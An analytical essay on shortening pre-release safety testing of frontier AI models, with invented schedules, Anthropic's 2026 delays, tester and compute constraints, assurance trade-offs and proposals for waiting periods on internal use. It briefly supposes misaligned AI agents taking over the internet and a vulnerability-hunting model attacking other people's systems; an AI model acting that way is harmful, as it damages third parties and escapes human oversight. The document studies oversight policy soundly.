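On the invented schedule, the designs together can cut the time from the end of training to release from eleven weeks to four.

| Step | Original | Combined | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up access | 2 weeks | 0 | The developer and testers settle it during training |
| Agreeing the tests | 1 week | 0 | They settle this during training too |
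| Capability tests | 4 weeks | 1 week | Full tests run on a checkpoint, with a bridging test on the final model |
| Safeguard tests | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | None, because testers need the final model |
| Review and decision | 2 weeks | 1 week | Reviewers have already read the earlier evidence |
| Total | 11 weeks | 4 weeks | |

Embedded evaluators wouldn't shorten this further, since the weeks they save on getting access and reaching agreement have already been saved. Conditional approval wouldn't either, because the human study it would postpone has already finished. A limited release could start after the first week, once the bridging test is over.

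The four-week figure is realistic only if every test goes well and testers are free when training ends. The seven-week saving also requires that the developer would otherwise have waited eleven weeks.

### Whether developers wait for their testers

Faster testing often doesn't seem to shorten the time to release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days to study a model instead of weeks. METR had GPT-5 for longer than most, but it shared its preliminary results only six days before the release, according to miclchen. If a company has already chosen its launch date and testers have to fit around it, faster testing won't move the date, but it will improve assurance by letting testers finish more of their work in time.

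Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers therefore can't insist that a company wait.

Testing is more likely to delay a release if a rule forces the developer to wait for it. Under AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, testers often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially novel system. A law that required an evaluation of that length would add four weeks to the release schedule of every developer it covered. The first premise therefore fits the rules some people propose better than it fits what companies did in 2026.

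### What delayed Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic disclosed three delays on 30 November, and testing seems to have caused only part of one of them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve. Faster tests could have revealed the problem sooner, but engineers would still have had to fix it.

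In the second delay, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, at least six weeks later. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. None of the testing designs could shorten this delay, because it comes before training and they only reduce the time between the end of training and release.

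Johnson says the release pause is six weeks long, but Constantin and the Associated Press report by Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, both say the six weeks apply to pretraining. The release pause has no fixed length, as one would expect when a company is waiting for a repair.

In the third delay, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Faster tests might have shortened the part of that delay spent on testing, but not the rest.

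### How repairs change the schedule

Suppose the safeguard tests on the invented schedule show that a classifier misses too many requests for help with hacking. Engineers need six weeks to repair it, and testers need two more to attack it again. The model then comes out after 12 weeks on the combined schedule and 19 on the original one. The designs still save seven weeks, but that is 37% of the original schedule instead of 64%.

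If T is the time to release when everything passes and q is the chance that the safeguards fail once, then

average time to release = T + q × (repair time + retest time).

With a one-in-four chance of failure, the averages are 6 weeks and 13 weeks. A developer that often fails its safeguard tests would probably gain more from better safeguards than from quicker tests.

The bridging test can also reduce the time saved. If it triggers a full retest of the model's capabilities, the combined schedule grows from four weeks to eight. That is still three weeks shorter than the original plan, but a developer that skipped checkpoint testing and kept the other designs could have released the model after seven weeks.

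Hurried testing can also appear to save time because it misses faults. Suppose thorough tests would find a failed safeguard in 25 of 100 releases, and hurried tests would find one in only 15. If each repair and retest takes eight weeks, this work adds an average of 2 weeks per release with thorough tests and 1.2 weeks with hurried ones. The further saving of 0.8 weeks comes entirely from releasing ten faulty safeguards to the public. A fair comparison between two testing designs has to use releases with the same faults, or count only the time the tests take.

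### Starting the repair before training ends

Early testing can remove much of the repair delay if testers find the fault while the model is still in training, because engineers can then work on it during weeks when the model couldn't have been released anyway. The final safeguard tests, which have to happen regardless, also serve as the retest.

| When testers find the faulty safeguard | When the six-week repair ends | Release after training ends |
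|---|---|---|
| Five weeks before training ends | End of week 1 | 4 weeks |
| Three weeks before | End of week 3 | 6 weeks |
| One week before | End of week 5 | 8 weeks |
| At the end of the final safeguard tests | End of week 9 | 12 weeks |

In the first case, the repair finishes at the same time as the bridging test, so it adds no delay. Finding the fault early can therefore save eight weeks, which is more than all the designs save when nothing goes wrong.

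Finding and fixing faults early works best for safeguards outside the model. If a classifier misses certain requests, engineers can collect examples and retrain it without waiting for the final checkpoint. The model's refusals are harder to fix early because later training may undo the fix. Testers also can't find a fault early if it appears only in the finished system.

Repairing a safeguard takes staff as well as time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Moving engineers from training to safeguard repair may help a company fix its current model sooner but delay its next one.

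It is unclear how much Anthropic's classifiers would have benefited from earlier testing, because the company may have known about the weakness for months without knowing how to fix it. Engineers in the invented schedule always succeed in six weeks, but real ones may have to try several methods. An early warning then shortens the delay without removing it.

### Too few testers and a new model every few weeks

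Moving tests earlier doesn't reduce the work. On the original schedule, each model takes a testing team six weeks, four for capabilities and two for safeguards. The combined schedule adds a week for the bridging test, making seven. If a developer releases a model every eight weeks, one team can keep up, though it will be busy 88% of the time. If a new model arrives every four weeks, one team falls three weeks further behind with each model.

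At that pace, the checkpoint tests for the next model also fall in the same four weeks as the final tests and review of the current one, so the people who would explain an odd result in the finished model are busy with the next one. A second team would solve this if the developer could find enough people to staff it.

Computing power is also limited. Axios reported that outside testers often share a single connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can use it. Suppose a hacking test needs 5,000 attempts of two million tokens each, or ten billion tokens, and four groups equally share a limit of one billion tokens a day. Each group would need 40 days to finish the test, compared with ten if it had the whole limit to itself. A standing access agreement that doesn't specify the computing allowance could therefore save two weeks of paperwork but still leave the test unfinished.

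Harder tests also cost more to write. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the tasks might not stay secret for long after the first model attempted them. One AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the model could end up attacking other people's systems.

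Release dates may therefore come to depend on the supply of testers, computing power and hard tasks, however well the developer arranges the testing steps. Extra money would help most with computing power. Experienced testers take longer to find. A developer could make better use of them by testing minor updates lightly and saving long studies for models much more capable than their predecessors.

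### Whether the losses of assurance add up

Each design has a small effect on assurance when a developer uses it alone. To see what happens when a developer combines them, take the earlier example of a model with a 5% chance of a danger and full tests that find it 90% of the time. The chance of releasing the danger is 0.5%. Three designs then raise it as follows:

| Change | Chance of releasing the danger |
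|---|---|
| Testing a checkpoint, with a one-week bridging test | 0.9% |
| Rolling review, if reviewers come to dismiss one warning in ten | 0.95% |
| Agreed tests, if a fixed list finds 5% fewer dangers | 0.7% |
| All three, if they lose entirely different dangers | 1.6% |
| All three, if their losses are independent | 1.5% |
| All three, if they lose the same dangers | 0.95% |

The losses from different designs overlap when several designs would miss the same danger. For example, a hacking skill that appears late in training could be absent from the checkpoint and also missing from a list of tests written months before. The total loss is then smaller than the sum of the separate losses, because the sum counts the same danger more than once.

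But one design can also weaken the protection that another relies on. The 0.9% chance for checkpoint testing depends on the bridging test finding half of the dangers that arise late. If testers have to choose the test's questions from the agreed list and it finds only a quarter of those dangers, the chance rises to 1.15%. Reviewers who have already accepted the checkpoint results may also be reluctant to order a retest.

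The effect is larger for the time that staff spend with the model before release. In the earlier example of a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions, cutting eleven weeks to nine raised the chance that staff never see the failure only from 0.4% to 1.1%. Cutting to four weeks raises it to 14%. That increase is about five times the sum of the increases from the separate designs, because each week a developer removes raises the chance by more when fewer weeks are left.

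A limited release could make up for this. If 500 customers start after the first week and each completes 100 sessions a week, the failure should occur about 15 times before general release. The developer could also let more of its staff use late checkpoints, as long as it has tested them well enough for internal use.

The combined schedule should preserve most of the assurance about the assembled safeguards, since testers still attack the finished system for two weeks. Assurance about capabilities depends on how much the model learns after the checkpoint. Alignment is the greatest concern because the model's tendencies can change late in training, and the schedule leaves only three weeks to study them in the final model before the review begins.

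### What a few weeks are worth

Supporters of faster release point to the benefits people miss while they wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that a cure for the disease that killed his father came only a few years after his father's death. A month's delay in useful medical research could lead to deaths. But a developer can give medical researchers early access without releasing the model to everyone, so the argument supports limited release more strongly than a shorter wait before general release.

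The other worry is competition. Ortutay reports that Amodei thinks only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Seven weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But a developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one, so a later release doesn't delay its research by the same amount. If every American developer had to test for the same length of time, none would fall behind the others.

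*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US could probably slow even development itself without losing its lead over China, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as American export controls no longer working. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day its delay was announced, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, though a single day's price is weak evidence.

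A rough calculation shows when the extra speed is worth the risk. A developer can release the model after seven weeks without checkpoint testing, so checkpoint testing saves only the last three weeks, and it raises the chance of releasing a dangerous model by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the new model is worth $5 a week more than the old one to each of 50 million users. Releasing it three weeks earlier is then worth $750 million. Dividing that by 0.4% gives about $190 billion, so the earlier release is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would do less than $190 billion of harm.

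The harm from most fraud or bad advice would fall well below this figure, but some dangers might not. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model that might be capable of this, saving three weeks would not be worth the risk. All the numbers in the calculation are open to dispute, but a developer who disagrees with the result would at least have to say which of them it rejects.

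### The case for slower progress

Some people want AI to advance more slowly regardless of how long testing takes. Amodei opposes a halt but wants to pace development so that safety work can keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. Amodei made one part of the idea more definite by proposing a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under this proposal, a model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building ever stronger successors faster than people can understand them.

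Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During those two weeks, it won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

This wait applies to the developer's use of the model in its own research and needn't delay public release. A developer could release a model after four weeks but keep it out of its own research for 60 days. Other companies might then use the public version for their research, which would weaken the limit and put the developer at a disadvantage. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo distinguish waits that cover only internal use from waits that also cover outside use. The second kind would be fairer to the developer but harder to enforce, since someone would have to determine how millions of customers were using the model.

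Most of the critics think the wait is too short. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone it by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

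Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) would instead limit research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power, which they estimate would gain about a year. Häggström (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026) thinks development should stop altogether. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objected on different grounds, that the September essay's proposals favour Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. The second objection could also be made about the 14-day wait, since Anthropic calls it an experiment.

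In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would scare off investors and leave AI stuck for a long time. That may be a serious objection to stopping development, but it is a weak one to a few more weeks of testing.

Someone who wants slower progress needn't oppose faster tests. Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay suggests that a short interruption slows progress little if research continues, and withholding a finished model from the public may slow it even less. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. One danger is that a company's private models move further ahead of anything outsiders can examine. Releasing a well-tested model sooner would narrow that gap, though faster tests could also speed up progress if the developer used them to start internal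 research earlier.

### Using the time for deeper tests

A developer could keep some of the seven weeks for testing. If it arranges access and tests early and uses rolling review, it can run the full four weeks of capability tests on the final model and still release it after seven weeks. The earlier tests on checkpoints would then give early warning of problems, and nobody would have to base the release decision on them.

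It could also keep the original date and spend the other four weeks on questions that short tests can't answer. Testers could study how groups of AI agents behave over several days, or give the model much more computing power for each task. They could also investigate results that puzzled them the first time. Running more of the same automated questions would be a poor use of the time because they would tend to miss the same dangers.

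Amodei asked in September what developers would have done with extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to show many of the problems that matter now. The same question applies to a few weeks of testing. If testers have no computing power or no plan for a deeper study, the model will sit unused. The developer should therefore reserve staff and computing power before training ends.

Competition will push companies to use the time saved by faster testing to launch earlier, and a fixed minimum testing period could remove that temptation. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes such a minimum for internal use. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies a checkpoint's exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set period, initially ten days and perhaps rising to 90. Training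 could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints.

Under such a rule, finishing the tests on the third day wouldn't let staff start any sooner. Testers could use the other seven days to look for problems that take longer to appear, which is why annawang thinks the minimum may have to rise as models improve. A minimum for public release would have a similar effect, but it would also delay clearly harmless models. Legislators could avoid much of that delay by applying the minimum only to models substantially more capable than those already released.
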